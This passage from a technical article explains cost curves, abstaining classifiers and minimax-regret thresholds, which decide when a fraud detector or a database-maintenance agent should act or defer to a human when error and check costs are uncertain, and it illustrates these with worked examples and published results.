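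"Linear" and "quadratic" are two kinds of discriminant analysis, a classical statistical method. In the two medical cases, the LC index reverses the AUC ranking. However, Adams and Hand chose the medical cost ranges for illustration, and only the two financial ranges came from discussions with bankers. The test sets were also small, with 78 people for heart disease, and the index does not account for sampling error.

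Adams and Hand concede that the triangle is arbitrary and that drawing it over the raw ratio would give a different distribution, but they argue that experts' opinions are too vague for this to matter. That is plausible when the range is 5 to 10, but much less plausible for an agent's errors. If an expert says an error is between 10 and 10,000 times as costly as a deferral, most likely 100 times, a triangle on Adams and Hand's axis gives ratios above 1,000 a weight of about 0.1%, compared with 17% on a logarithmic scale and 82% on the raw ratio. With ranges this wide, the choice of axis could change which classifier is rated better.

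### Does the size of a difference mean anything?

The LC index records which classifier has the lower loss, but not how much lower it is. Adams and Hand considered plotting the difference in loss, in what they called a loss difference plot, but rejected it because an expert who supplies only a cost ratio leaves the scale of the costs unspecified. Error costs of 2 and 1 have the same ratio as costs of 20 and 10, but the losses are ten times larger in the second case. Adams and Hand concluded that losses at different cost pairs are not comparable, so they kept only the sign of the difference.

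Drummond and Holte agree that absolute losses cannot be computed from a cost ratio, but they think loss can still be measured as a fraction of the worst possible loss. Multiplying both costs by ten multiplies both losses by ten, so this fraction, the normalised cost, stays the same. They warn that from a cost curve "no statement at all can be made about the absolute cost" of using a classifier.

Comparing the two fraud detectors shows how far each side is right. On 600 accounts, the strict detector misses 55 frauds and raises 25 false alarms, while the loose one misses 5 and raises 225. Suppose a miss costs between 2 and 10 times as much as a false alarm.

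| | If a miss costs 2 times as much | If a miss costs 10 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Gap on the cost curve | loose is worse by 0.14 | strict is worse by 0.20 |
| Gap in money if a false alarm costs $10 | loose is worse by $1,000 | strict is worse by $3,000 |
| Gap in money if a miss costs $100 | loose is worse by $5,000 | strict is worse by $3,000 |

Within a column, the cost curve shows how much more one detector costs than the other, which the LC index does not. At a ratio of 10, the strict detector costs 2.1 times as much as the loose one, whatever the currency or scale. Comparisons between the two columns can mislead. The strict detector looks riskier on the cost curve because its gap is 0.20, against 0.14 for the loose one. That ranking also holds in money if the false alarm cost is fixed and the miss cost is uncertain, but if the miss cost is fixed and the false alarm cost is uncertain,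 the loose detector can lose more. An owner who wants to limit the worst loss therefore has to know which cost is uncertain, as well as the range of the ratio.

The same problem affects averages. Drummond and Holte point out that the area under a cost curve is the expected normalised cost if every PC(+) is equally likely, and that a developer can substitute any other distribution. This averages heights from different parts of the axis, so it gives an average monetary cost only if the worst possible loss is the same throughout. For this reason, Adams and Hand had explicitly refused to treat their index as an expected loss. Hand later moved some way towards averaging in *Measuring classifier performance* (2009), which separates the total of the two error costs from their ratio and averages the minimum loss over a distribution of ratios.

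### Expensive errors at the edge of the plot

The agent's choice between acting and deferring can also be shown on a cost plot, again with its wrong decisions as the positives. For the 1,000 proposed deletions and a $5 check, PC(+) is 0.53 if a wrong deletion costs $100, 0.92 if it costs $1,000, and 0.999 if it costs $100,000. If an owner puts the cost between $1,000 and $100,000, that hundredfold range takes up only the last twelfth of the axis. In a 1995 study of cost-sensitive decision trees, Peter Turney plotted the cost ratio on a logarithmic scale to handle very large values. Drummond and Holte consider this unnecessary because PC(+) never exceeds 1. For plots that people read by eye, Turney's scale seems better suited to agents with rare and very expensive errors.

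As with the hull, the estimates are weakest where errors are most expensive. Drummond and Holte show how to make this visible by drawing a confidence band around a cost line, using resampling. In their example, a classifier gets 16 of 20 positives and 6 of 10 negatives right. The procedure has three steps:

1. Simulate a new test with 20 positives and 10 negatives, giving each positive an 80% chance of a correct label and each negative a 60% chance.
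2. Draw the cost line for the simulated results, and repeat at least 500 times.
3. At each PC(+), drop the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of the lines. The rest form a 90% band.

The band tends to be narrowest near the class mix of the test data and wider towards both ends. In this example the standard error is about 8 points at its smallest, 9 at the right edge and 15 at the left edge. The height of the line at the right edge is FN, so adding test cases narrows the band there only if they are cases the agent would get wrong.

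The difference between two classifiers can be statistically significant even when their separate confidence bands overlap, because classifiers tested on the same cases often make the same mistakes. Drummond and Holte therefore resample the two classifiers' results together, recording how often both are right, both are wrong, or only one is right, and draw a confidence band around the difference. In one of their examples, the difference is significant only when PC(+) is above 0.7.

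ROC plots remain better for some purposes. If staff can check only a fixed number of cases, that limit is a line on an ROC plot. On a cost plot it becomes a point with a negative PC(+), which may be far off the left edge. Drummond and Holte recommend ROC plots for such limits and for systems that rank cases without deciding them.

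## What changes when the system may also defer, at an unknown price?

The fraud detectors in the last two sections had to classify every account as fraud or not. Suppose the team can also send an account to an investigator. Chow's rule applies when a missed fraud and a false alarm cost the same, but they rarely do, so the team now faces uncertain costs for missed frauds, false alarms and investigations.

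### Two thresholds

We measure every cost relative to that of a missed positive, so a miss costs 1, a false alarm costs μ and a deferral costs ν. If a miss costs $250, a false alarm $10 and a deferral $5, then μ is 0.04 and ν is 0.02. If a case is positive with probability p, answering no costs p on average and answering yes costs (1 − p)μ. Deferring costs ν whatever p is.

Saying no is cheaper than deferring when p is below ν. Saying yes is cheaper than deferring when (1 − p)μ is below ν, which means p is above 1 − ν/μ. The system should therefore say no below ν, yes above 1 − ν/μ, and defer in between. With the costs above, the team should clear an account if the probability of fraud is below 2%, flag it above 50%, and check the rest.

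At both thresholds the team accepts an expected loss of $5, the price of a check. That means a 2% chance of error when it clears an account and a 50% chance when it flags one, so a single limit on the error probability no longer works.

### The most a deferral can cost

The two thresholds leave room for deferral only if ν is below 1 − ν/μ. Rearranging gives the condition

ν < μ/(1 + μ).

Without deferral, the expected cost of the better answer is highest at p = μ/(1 + μ), where yes and no both have an expected cost of μ/(1 + μ). Deferring therefore never helps if it costs more than that. This maximum is the peak of Hilden and Glasziou's tent graph. In their example, where the two errors lose 90 and 10 units, referring a patient to a specialist would have to cost less than 9 units to be worthwhile.

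In dollars, the limit is the product of the two error costs divided by their sum. For error costs of $250 and $10, it is $9.62.

| A miss costs as much as | Limit as a share of a miss | Limit as a share of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | 50% | 50% |
| 4 false alarms | 20% | 80% |
| 25 false alarms (μ = 1/25) | 3.85% | 96% |
| 1,000 false alarms | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The highest price at which deferral is worthwhile is always between half and all of the cheaper error's cost. When the two error costs are far apart, the higher one hardly affects this limit. If the agent that maintains a customer database loses $2 by leaving a duplicate in place and $500 by wrongly deleting a record, asking an employee is worthwhile only if a check costs less than $1.99, so a $5 check never is. If a leftover duplicate costs $20, the limit is $19.23. With a $5 check, the agent should then leave the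 record alone when the probability of a duplicate is below 25%, delete it above 99%, and ask in between. If a wrong deletion cost $500,000, the upper threshold would rise to 99.999%, but the limit would rise only to just under $20. An owner who can't price the worst error may therefore still be able to tell whether asking could ever be worthwhile.

### Two points on the hull

Thresholds on p require calibrated probabilities. In 2000, Francesco Tortorella proposed finding the two thresholds on the ROC curve instead, by minimising total cost. This method requires only a score that ranks cases well. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, note that the two approaches are equivalent in theory but cite studies in which the ROC version did better on real data. Tortorella used one deferral cost for both classes, while Pietraszek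 (2005), in *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis*, allowed that cost to differ between them.

Pietraszek builds a deferring system from two ordinary classifiers, a strict one and a loose one. The system gives their answer when they agree and defers when they disagree. The loose classifier must flag everything the strict one flags, which is always true of two thresholds on a single score. Other pairs, such as two sets of rules, can violate this requirement, but Pietraszek found that they usually do so in only a small fraction of cases and that the method still worked well.

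Assume that the fraud team's strict and loose detectors meet the requirement. They then divide the 600 accounts like this:

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 45 | 25 | Flag |
| Only the loose one flags | 50 | 200 | Check |
| Neither flags | 5 | 275 | Clear |

With the costs above, the 25 false alarms cost $250, the 250 checks cost $1,250 and the 5 missed frauds cost $1,250, for a total of $2,750. The loose detector alone would cost $3,500, and checking every account would cost $3,000.

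To find the best pair, Pietraszek (2004), in *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis*, a longer report with the same title, rearranges the total cost into two parts. One depends only on the strict classifier and the other only on the loose one, so the team can choose them separately, as if it were solving two yes-or-no problems:

- For the strict classifier, a miss costs only d, the price of a check, because the account goes to an investigator instead. A false alarm costs its full price minus d.
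- For the loose classifier, a miss costs its full price minus d, and a false alarm costs only d.

Each problem has its own iso-performance line, and the best classifier is the point where that line touches the hull. With five honest accounts per fraudulent one, the slope for the strict classifier is 5 × (10 − 5)/5 = 5, and the slope for the loose one is 5 × 5/(250 − 5), or about 0.10. On the hull from the earlier section, the first line touches at the strict detector and the second at the loose one, so this pair is the cheapest available. As the price of a check rises, the slopes get closer, and they are equal when a check costs $9.62.

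Deferral can cost less than that limit and still not be worthwhile. Among the 250 disputed accounts, 20% are fraudulent, so flagging one costs $8 on average. A $9 check is under the limit, but flagging the whole group is cheaper. Deferral is worthwhile at prices just under the limit only if some cases have a fraud probability near 3.85%, where flagging and not flagging have the same expected cost.

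A delay may also cost more for one class than for the other, for example because a thief keeps spending during the investigation. Pietraszek's general condition can be written as the sum of two ratios, the cost of deferring a positive over the cost of a miss and the cost of deferring a negative over the cost of a false alarm. If the sum exceeds 1, a single classifier that never defers is best. With checks at $25 for a fraudulent account and $5 for an honest one, the sum is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, so deferral can reduce the total cost. If deferring a fraudulent account costs $150 instead, the sum is 1.1 and it can't.

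### Three models on fifteen datasets

In Pietraszek's simulations, the deferral costs strongly affected how many cases the system deferred, and he thought many users would struggle to estimate these costs. He therefore compared the cost-based model above with two that need no deferral price. The bounded-abstention model caps the share of cases deferred. If 100 cases arrive per hour and staff can handle 20, the cap is 20%. The bounded-improvement model caps the average cost of the cases the system decides. Franc and colleagues later generalised all three models.

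The last two models have no simple formula for the slopes, and Pietraszek solved them numerically. Their best thresholds may also fall between the hull's corners. In his counterexample, both classes are equally common, both errors cost 1, and the hull has one corner, which catches every positive at a false positive rate of 50%. The average cost there is 0.25. With deferral capped at 15%, no pair of corners allows any deferral, but a strict classifier slightly left of the corner lowers the average cost to about 0.235.

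He tested the models on 15 public datasets from the University of California, Irvine, including medical, credit and voting records, with naive Bayes as the base classifier. He ran each model 180 times, covering every combination of the 15 datasets, three ratios between the error costs (a false alarm costing half as much as a miss, the same, or twice as much) and four settings of the deferral cost or the cap.

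| Model | Runs with a significantly lower cost than the best classifier that never defers | How closely the result matched the request |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-based | 152 of 180 | no target set |
| Bounded-abstention | 179 of 180 | deferral rate 8% above the target on average |
| Bounded-improvement | not reported | cost reduction 31% above the target on average, with large variation |

The 152 runs are more informative because the cost-based model includes the cost of deferrals. The bounded-abstention model counts only the cost of decided cases, so almost any sensible deferral improves its score. The error costs never differed by more than a factor of two, so these tests provide little evidence about a system whose worst error costs hundreds of times more than its mildest.

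### From ranges of costs to ranges of thresholds

The lower threshold is the price of a check divided by the cost of a miss. The upper one is 1 minus the ratio of the price of a check to the cost of a false alarm. If the owner knows each cost only within a range, each threshold becomes an interval. For example, if a miss costs $200 to $250, a false alarm $10 to $20 and a check $5 to $8, the lower threshold is between 2% and 4%, and the upper one is between 20% and 75%.

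| Probability of fraud | What the admitted costs support |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | Clear |
| 2% to 4% | Clear or check |
| 4% to 20% | Check |
| 20% to 75% | Check or flag |
| Above 75% | Flag |

There are now two contested zones, one for each kind of error. The false alarm zone is much wider because the cost of a false alarm is relatively less certain and the threshold is more sensitive to it. If a check could cost as much as $15, the zones would overlap and no probability would clearly call for a check. An account with a 5% probability of fraud could then be checked, flagged or cleared, depending on the costs. If a check costs $5, the team should buy it. If it costs $15, the team should flag the account if a false alarm costs $10, but clear it if a false alarm costs $20 and a miss costs $200.

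Owners should set the ranges in money before calculating ratios. With the original ranges, μ runs from 0.04 to 0.1 and ν from 0.02 to 0.04. Treating these ranges as independent gives an upper threshold anywhere from 0% to 80%, instead of 20% to 75%, because it includes combinations that can't occur, such as a miss that costs $250 in one ratio and $200 in the other. The two thresholds are also linked, because a more expensive check raises the lower one and reduces the upper one. For example, the lower threshold can't be 4%, which requires an $8 check, while the upper one is 75%, which requires a $5 check.

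### Abstention windows

Another way to deal with uncertain costs is to calculate the best thresholds for every combination of μ and ν and plot the results. *On Abstaining Classifiers* (Friedel, 2005) does this for any two-class system that produces scores. It defines a case's margin as its score for the positive class minus its score for the negative class. An abstention window is a pair of margins. The system classifies a case as negative at or below the lower margin, classifies it as positive at or above the upper one, and defers in between. The best window has the lowest total cost on a validation set, which consists of labelled cases held out from training.

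Her introductory example has ten cases, half of them positive. Saying yes whenever the margin is positive gets six right. A window from −0.25 to 0.15 defers two cases, both of them errors, and the system gets six of the remaining eight right. Accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, but a single threshold at −0.35 would do better without deferral, getting eight of the ten right. A window from −0.35 to 0.35 defers five cases and makes no errors. If both types of error cost the same, this window beats the best single threshold when a deferral costs less than 0.4 of an error.

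Friedel also proves the condition on ν without assuming calibrated probabilities. Suppose a window defers a positives and b negatives. The owner could say yes to all of them at a cost of bμ, or no to all of them at a cost of a. Deferral is worthwhile only if its cost, (a + b)ν, is less than both. Dividing the first inequality by μ and adding the second gives (a + b)ν(1 + 1/μ) < a + b, which is the same as ν < μ/(1 + μ). The condition applies to any group of cases, however poor the scores.

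### Cost surfaces

A two-class cost curve needs one axis for costs. Deferral brings the number of independent ratios to two, so Friedel's plots have two horizontal axes and show expected cost as height. Each window is a plane above these axes, and a classifier's surface is the lowest plane at each point, just as the lower envelope of a cost curve is the lowest line at each point. Friedel offers two versions of these plots.

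| | Class frequencies uncertain | Class frequencies fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Base | x and y, the positives' and negatives' shares of the worst-case cost | μ and ν |
| Height | Cost as a fraction of the worst case | Cost per case as a fraction of a miss |
| Always say no | x | Share of positives |
| Always say yes | y | Share of negatives × μ |
| Always defer | 1 − x − y | ν |

The worst case in the first version is an impossible system that gets every case wrong and also defers every case. Friedel needs this worst case to extend Drummond and Holte's normalisation to three costs. The first version is hard to read because a change in the class mix moves both coordinates. In her example, a missed positive costs 6, a false positive costs 4 and a deferral costs 2. When the classes are equally common, x is 3/7 and y is 2/7. If positives fall to 40% of cases, both become 6/17.

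It also assumes, as an approximation, that the overall deferral rate stays the same when the class mix changes. The pair of fraud detectors defers 50% of fraudulent accounts and 40% of honest ones, so its overall rate is 42% with five honest accounts per fraudulent one and 45% when the two are equally common. The error is small here but could be large for a system that defers mostly positives.

In the second version, an owner can mark the plausible ranges of μ and ν on the base and look only at that part of the surface. If a miss is the more expensive error, μ is at most 1, and she can ignore the part with ν above 1/2 because deferral never lowers the cost there. Heights at different points can be compared in money only if the cost of a miss is the same at each. The owner can also reuse the plot for a different class mix. To go from 50% positives to 80% with μ = 0.8 and ν = 0.4, she reads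 the height at μ = 0.2 and ν = 0.25 and multiplies it by 1.6.

Friedel compares two classifiers by subtracting one's surface from the other's. For more than two, she maps which classifier has the lowest cost at each point.

### Computing a surface in linear time

A validation set with 3,217 different scores has about 5 million possible windows, and the developer needs the best one at every point on a grid of costs. Friedel avoids this search with two results. When ν is at or below the limit, the best window always contains the best single threshold. The lower and upper edges of the window can also be chosen separately. The procedure for one pair of costs is then:

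1. Sort the cases by margin.
2. Go through them once to find the best single threshold.
3. Move down from that threshold, keeping a running total of the cost, to find the best lower edge.
4. Move up from it in the same way to find the best upper edge.

After the developer sorts the cases once, the time for each grid point grows in proportion to the number of cases. For the whole surface, Friedel also uses the fact that the best window never widens as ν rises, so each search can stop at the edges of the previous window. Similarly, the best single threshold never moves down as μ rises. These shortcuts save time in practice, but the worst-case total is still proportional to the number of cases times the number of grid points.

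### Gene fragments and toxic chemicals

Friedel tested the windows on three problems. In the first, the classifier had to decide whether each of 3,217 gene fragments from infected plants belonged to barley or to a fungus that attacks it. In the other two, it had to predict which of 684 chemicals cause mutations and which of 408 cause cancer. She assumed both kinds of error cost the same. A deferral cost 1/5 of an error in the first two problems and 2/5 in the third, where lower deferral costs made the system defer nearly everything.

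The table gives her results for a support vector machine, one of five learning methods she tried. The last three columns, calculated from her figures, give the approximate cost per 100 cases if each error costs 1.

| Problem | Accuracy without deferral | Deferred | Accuracy on decided cases | Cost without deferral | Cost with window | Cost of deferring everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene fragments | 92.9% | 11.3% | 96.3% | 7.1 | 5.5 | 20 |
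| Mutations | 75.3% | 67.3% | 81.3% | 24.7 | 19.6 | 20 |
| Cancer | 56.9% | 56.4% | 62.3% | 43.1 | 39.0 | 40 |

Accuracy on the decided cases rose in all three problems, but on the two chemical problems the window cost only slightly less than sending every chemical to the laboratory. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, had a lower cost on mutations, about 18. The classifier was clearly useful alongside deferral only on the gene fragments, where it was already good.

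The cost surfaces for the mutation data show that the deferral price can change which classifier is best. Without deferral, a version of the C4.5 decision tree program was the most accurate of the five methods, at 76.8%, compared with 72.8% for random forests. But on the surface with fixed class frequencies, random forests had the lower cost wherever the deferral price was low enough for the system to defer, or where μ was below about 0.4. The decision tree had the lower cost when ν was above 0.4 and μ above 0.6, where the system never defers. An owner who knew only that ν was above 0.2 and μ below 0.3 could still choose random forests. Friedel warns that many of the differences were small and that she did not test their statistical significance.

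### Deferring without prices

Some methods need no prices. Guan and colleagues propose BA2 ("bounded abstention with two constraints"), which takes one cap on the share of positives that the system defers and another on the share of negatives. It starts with the strict and loose thresholds at opposite ends of the ROC curve, so that the system defers everything. It then moves them towards each other in steps of 0.01 in the false positive rate until both caps hold, keeping the two deferral rates in roughly the same proportion as the caps. It aims to maximise the AUC, which does not involve costs.

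One test compared BA2 with Pietraszek's bounded-abstention model, using a limit of 10% for both. The data covered abalone, a shellfish, and had 335 positives among 4,177 examples.

| Method | Positives deferred | Negatives deferred | Positives caught (sensitivity) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA2, both caps 10% | 9.0% | 9.6% | 78.2% | 0.866 |
| Pietraszek, equal error costs | 29.7% | 8.4% | 46.4% | 0.847 |
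| Pietraszek, a miss costs twice as much | 10.8% | 10.3% | 77.8% | 0.866 |

BA2 looks far better than Pietraszek's model when that model assigns equal costs to both errors, but almost identical to it when a miss costs twice as much as a false alarm. On these data, BA2's two equal caps had nearly the same effect as doubling the cost of a miss. The match was looser on a German credit dataset, where sensitivity was 72% for BA2 and 83% for Pietraszek's model with the doubled cost.

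The earlier formulas can be reversed to find the prices implied by any pair of thresholds on p. The lower threshold is ν, and μ is the lower threshold divided by 1 minus the upper one. Deferring when p is between 10% and 60% therefore implies that a deferral costs 10% as much as a miss, and a false alarm 25% as much. When the ranking is coarse, caps on deferral imply ranges of prices. If the fraud team allows deferral of 50% of frauds and 40% of honest accounts, it ends up with the strict and loose detectors. This pair is cheapest only if a check costs between 0.36 and 0.8 times as much as a false alarm, and a miss costs between 5 and 56 times as much as a check. If a false alarm costs $10 and a check costs $2, the ratio is only 0.2, and the team should also be checking the 70 accounts that it flags automatically.

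Cost-free learning chooses the thresholds that maximise the mutual information between the system's output (yes, no or defer) and the true class, without using prices or caps. Mutual information measures how much the output reduces uncertainty about the class. For the three groups of accounts in the fraud example, this method flags the first, defers the second and clears the third.

This choice also has "equivalent" costs, which follow from how the mutual information changes when one more account moves from one output to another. Fraud makes up 45/70 of the flagged accounts and 5/280 of the cleared ones, a ratio of 36, whose logarithm is the implied cost of a miss. Honest accounts make up 275/280 of the cleared accounts and 25/70 of the flagged ones, a ratio of 2.75, whose logarithm is the implied cost of a false alarm. A miss therefore costs about 3.5 times as much as a false alarm. By the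 same calculation, deferring a fraudulent account costs about 1.15 times as much as a false alarm, and deferring an honest one costs about 0.2 times as much.

Nobody chose these prices, and they change with the data. If the number of honest accounts doubled while the detectors' error rates stayed the same, the implied cost of a miss would rise from 3.5 to 6.3 false alarms, even though each fraud did no more harm than before. The actual price of a check doesn't affect the result either. Splitting one output into two never reduces mutual information, so adding a third output never lowers the score, and the method would send the same 250 accounts to an investigator whether each check cost $1 or $1,000.

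## Which threshold limits the worst regret when costs lie within ranges?

Methods that need no prices ignore what the owner knows about them, and most owners know something. The owner of the agent that maintains a customer database, for example, might estimate that a check by an employee costs between $2 and $10, depending on who is free, and that a wrong deletion costs between $100 and $10,000. Minimax regret is one way to turn such ranges into a threshold. For each option, the owner finds the largest regret that any costs within the ranges could produce, then picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. The formulas and dollar figures for this agent follow from the definitions by elementary algebra and do not come from a published source.

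### The contested zone

Let the error cost C lie between C1 and C2 and the deferral cost d between d1 and d2, and suppose any combination of the two is possible. The cost ratio d/C then ranges from r1 = d1/C2 to r2 = d2/C1. Whatever the actual costs, acting has the lower expected cost if the error probability e is below r1, and deferring does if e is above r2. Between r1 and r2, the better choice depends on the actual costs.

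For the database agent, r1 is 2/10,000, or 0.02%, and r2 is 10/100, or 10%. A deletion with a 0.01% chance of being wrong can go ahead, and one with a 15% chance should go to the employee. The owner doesn't need better cost estimates to decide either case. A deletion with a 1% chance of being wrong is contested, because its expected error cost is between $1 and $100, while a check costs between $2 and $10.

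### One case at a time

The regret of wrongly acting, eC − d, is largest when errors are as expensive as possible and checks as cheap as possible, so the worst regret of acting on a contested case is eC2 − d1. Wrongly deferring is worst in the opposite situation, when its regret is d2 − eC1. As e rises, the first quantity grows and the second shrinks. They are equal when

eC2 − d1 = d2 − eC1,

which gives the threshold

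e* = (d1 + d2)/(C1 + C2).

Acting has the smaller worst regret when the error probability is below e*, and deferring does when it is above e*. For the database agent, e* is 12/10,100, or about 0.12%. At that probability, either choice could cost $9.88 more than the other. If the agent acts below e* and defers above it, its worst regret is lower at every other error probability.

Halving both sums gives the midpoints of the two ranges, so e* is the threshold Chow's rule gives for a $6 check and a $5,050 error. When the error range is wide, its midpoint depends almost entirely on its top. Cutting the lowest plausible error cost from $100 to $1 leaves e* at 0.12%, while raising the highest from $10,000 to $100,000 reduces it to 0.012%. This is a problem because the owner is usually least sure of the top of the range.

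The two costs may also be linked. For example, if expensive records need a senior employee to check them, the costs might run along a straight line from a $100 error with a $2 check to a $10,000 error with a $10 check. The contested zone then shrinks to between 0.1% and 2%. The threshold doesn't change, because the sums in the formula are the same, but the worst regret at the threshold falls from $9.88 to $1.88. Treating linked costs as independent therefore exaggerates the worst regret, though in this example it doesn't change the decision.

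### Flipping a coin

For a case at e*, the true costs might be those least favorable to acting or those least favorable to deferring. The agent can halve its worst expected regret by flipping a fair coin, because under either set of costs it then makes the wrong choice only half the time.

For other contested cases the coin should be biased. Suppose the agent defers with probability q. If acting is the mistake, its worst expected regret is (1 − q)(eC2 − d1), and if deferring is the mistake, it is q(d2 − eC1). The best q makes these equal:

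q = (eC2 − d1) / ((eC2 − d1) + (d2 − eC1)).

| Error probability | Worst regret of acting | Worst regret of deferring | Best chance of deferring | Worst regret with the coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $3.00 | $9.95 | 23% | $2.31 |
| 0.12% (e*) | $9.88 | $9.88 | 50% | $4.94 |
| 0.5% | $48.00 | $9.50 | 83% | $7.93 |
| 1% | $98.00 | $9.00 | 92% | $8.24 |
| 5% | $498.00 | $5.00 | 99% | $4.95 |

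The saving is much smaller away from e*. At an error probability of 1%, it is 76 cents compared with always deferring. Across all error probabilities, the largest worst regret falls from $9.88 to about $8.25 and now occurs near 0.9%.

Flipping a coin lowers only the average regret. Deleting a $10,000 record still costs $10,000 when a coin flip decided it. Two identical records can also be treated differently, as with mixed classifiers. An owner might reasonably decide that saving at most about $5 per case in a pessimistic scenario isn't worth having to explain this.

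### One pair of costs for every case

An agent that applies e* to thousands of deletions assumes an error cost of $10,000 when it evaluates acting and $100 when it evaluates deferring. If every deletion has the same error cost and the same deferral cost, these assumptions contradict each other. The owner should then compare whole policies, using one unknown pair of costs for all the cases.

A policy's expected cost per case is its error rate times C plus its deferral rate times d, so for a fixed policy it is linear in C and d. The lowest achievable cost is what Chow's rule would reach with the true costs, which is the average over cases of the smaller of eC and d. The smaller of two linear functions is concave, and so is an average of such functions. Regret is the policy's cost minus this lowest cost, which makes it convex, and a convex function over a rectangle of costs reaches its maximum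 at a corner. The owner can therefore find a policy's worst regret by checking only the four pairs of extreme costs.

For a policy with a single threshold, two pairs of costs are enough to find the worst regret. If the threshold is too high for the true costs, the agent acts too often, and the regret is largest at the highest error cost, C2, and the lowest deferral cost, d1. If the threshold is too low, the agent defers too often, and the regret is largest at the lowest error cost, C1, and the highest deferral cost, d2.

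The best threshold now depends on how the error probabilities are distributed. Suppose they are uniform between 0 and 10%. With a threshold of t and a true cost ratio of r, the agent mishandles the cases between t and r. These make up |t − r|/0.1 of all cases, and the average regret on them is C|t − r|/2, so the regret per case is C(t − r)²/0.2. Setting the regrets at the two extreme pairs equal gives

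10,000(t − 0.0002)²/0.2 = 100(0.1 − t)²/0.2.

Multiplying by 0.2 and taking square roots gives 100(t − 0.0002) = 10(0.1 − t), so t is 1.02/110, or 0.93%. This is almost eight times the case-by-case threshold.

| Threshold | Share of cases deferred | Worst regret per case if one pair of costs applies throughout | Worst regret per case if costs can differ between cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% (case by case) | 98.8% | $4.88 | $4.93 |
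| 0.93% (shared costs) | 90.7% | $4.12 | $8.23 |

The shared threshold lowers the worst regret by 76 cents per case, or about a sixth, although deferring every case would risk only $5.00. It is also less sensitive to the highest plausible error cost. If that cost rises tenfold to $100,000, the shared threshold falls to about a third of its value and the case-by-case threshold to about a tenth.

No other policy, even a randomized one, can have a worst regret below $4.12 here. Suppose the owner believed there was a 1 in 11 chance that an error costs $10,000 and a check $2, and that otherwise they cost $100 and $10. The average error cost would be $1,000 and the average check cost $9.27, so Chow's rule would give a threshold of 0.93%, and no policy would have a lower average regret under these beliefs. This threshold has a regret of $4.12 under both pairs of costs, so its average regret is also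 $4.12. Any other policy must therefore have a regret of at least $4.12 under at least one of the pairs.

Randomizing can still lower the worst regret when many cases share the same error probability. The 1,000 proposed deletions from the earlier example fall into five groups of 200, with error probabilities of 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 5% and 20%.

| Groups the agent decides itself | Regret per case if an error costs $10,000 and a check $2 | Regret per case if an error costs $100 and a check $10 |
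|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $6.48 |
| 0.1% | $1.60 | $4.50 |
| 0.1% and 0.5% | $11.20 | $2.60 |
| 0.1%, 0.5% and 2% | $50.80 | $1.00 |
| All but 20% | $150.40 | $0 |

The threshold at which the agent decides only the safest group has the smallest worst regret, $4.50. If the agent also decides roughly a quarter of the second group, chosen at random, the worst regret falls to about $4.02.

The right threshold depends on what the owner is unsure about. Many owners are unsure of a single fact, such as how much losing a customer's record hurts the business. The shared threshold still applies if the damage varies from record to record, as long as it is unrelated to the error probability, because only the average damage then matters. In the last column of this subsection's first table, the cases that look safest have the most expensive errors. This could happen with an agent whose bank transfers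 go wrong less often than its deletions but do more damage when they do. With the shared threshold, the owner could then lose twice as much as expected, so the cautious threshold of 0.12% is the better choice. Giving each type of action its own cost ranges and threshold would be better still.

### When the probability is the unknown

Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, study the same kind of decision in medicine, but they minimise the worst regret when the chance of illness is uncertain and the value of each outcome is known. In their example, a doctor can monitor a tumour that may be malignant or remove it. Dominitz and Manski assume that surgery leaves the patient equally well off whether or not the tumour was malignant. On their welfare scale, monitoring is worth 1 if the tumour is benign and 0 if it is malignant, and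 surgery is worth something in between. Monitoring corresponds to acting, surgery to deferring, and the loss of welfare from surgery to the cost ratio.

If surgery is worth 0.9, the doctor should operate when the chance of malignancy is above 10%. Suppose the doctor knows only that this chance is between 2% and 30%. The worst regret is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 for monitoring and 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08 for surgery, so surgery limits the worst regret. In general, operating does so if the midpoint of the probability range is above the threshold. The single-case rule for uncertain costs similarly uses the midpoints of the two cost ranges.

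That rule requires every identical patient to get the same treatment. According to Dominitz and Manski, Manski showed in 2009 that, without this requirement, minimising the worst regret means splitting identical patients between the two treatments whenever neither is better at every possible probability. In the tumour example, operating on 71% of identical patients would lower the worst regret from 0.08 to about 0.06.

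They also show that when the right threshold varies between patients, applying a single threshold to perfect predictions can lead to a higher worst regret than using no predictions. Suppose two equally common groups should have thresholds of 10% and 90%, the doctor has no prior information about anyone's risk, and a model then predicts every risk perfectly. With a single threshold of 50%, the worst regret is 0.4 per patient, because someone in the first group with a risk just under 50% goes without surgery. If the doctor instead ignores the model, operates on everyone in the first group and monitors everyone in the second, the worst regret is only 0.1.

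In a numerical test with four equally common types of patient, the right thresholds were 90%, 70%, 30% and 10%. Dominitz and Manski searched a grid of 194,481 combinations of risks for the highest regret.

| What the doctor uses | Worst regret |
|---|---|
| No data, best treatment for each type | 0.20 |
| True risks, best single threshold | 0.28 |
| True risks, right threshold for each type | 0 |
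| Risks estimated from 10 patients of each type, best single threshold | 0.18 |
| Risks estimated from 10 patients of each type, right thresholds | 0.04 |

When the doctor used a single threshold, noisy estimates did better than the true risks. Suppose the right threshold is 50%, but the doctor uses 10% and the patient's risk is 15%. A doctor who knows the true risk always operates by mistake. An estimate from ten patients falls at or below 10% more than half the time, so a doctor who relies on it makes the mistake in only 46% of samples. Dominitz and Manski conjecture that the noise may work somewhat like the deliberate coin flip.

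These results support separate thresholds for an agent's deletions and its bank transfers, but they do not show how to set them when the costs are unknown. Dominitz and Manski outline an extension in which the doctor estimates both the risk and the value of surgery, adds the two estimates and compares the sum with a threshold. They state the resulting minimax problem but do not solve it. They also fix the cost of a missed malignancy at 1, so the only unknown cost is measured relative to it, whereas the database agent's owner is unsure of two amounts of money.

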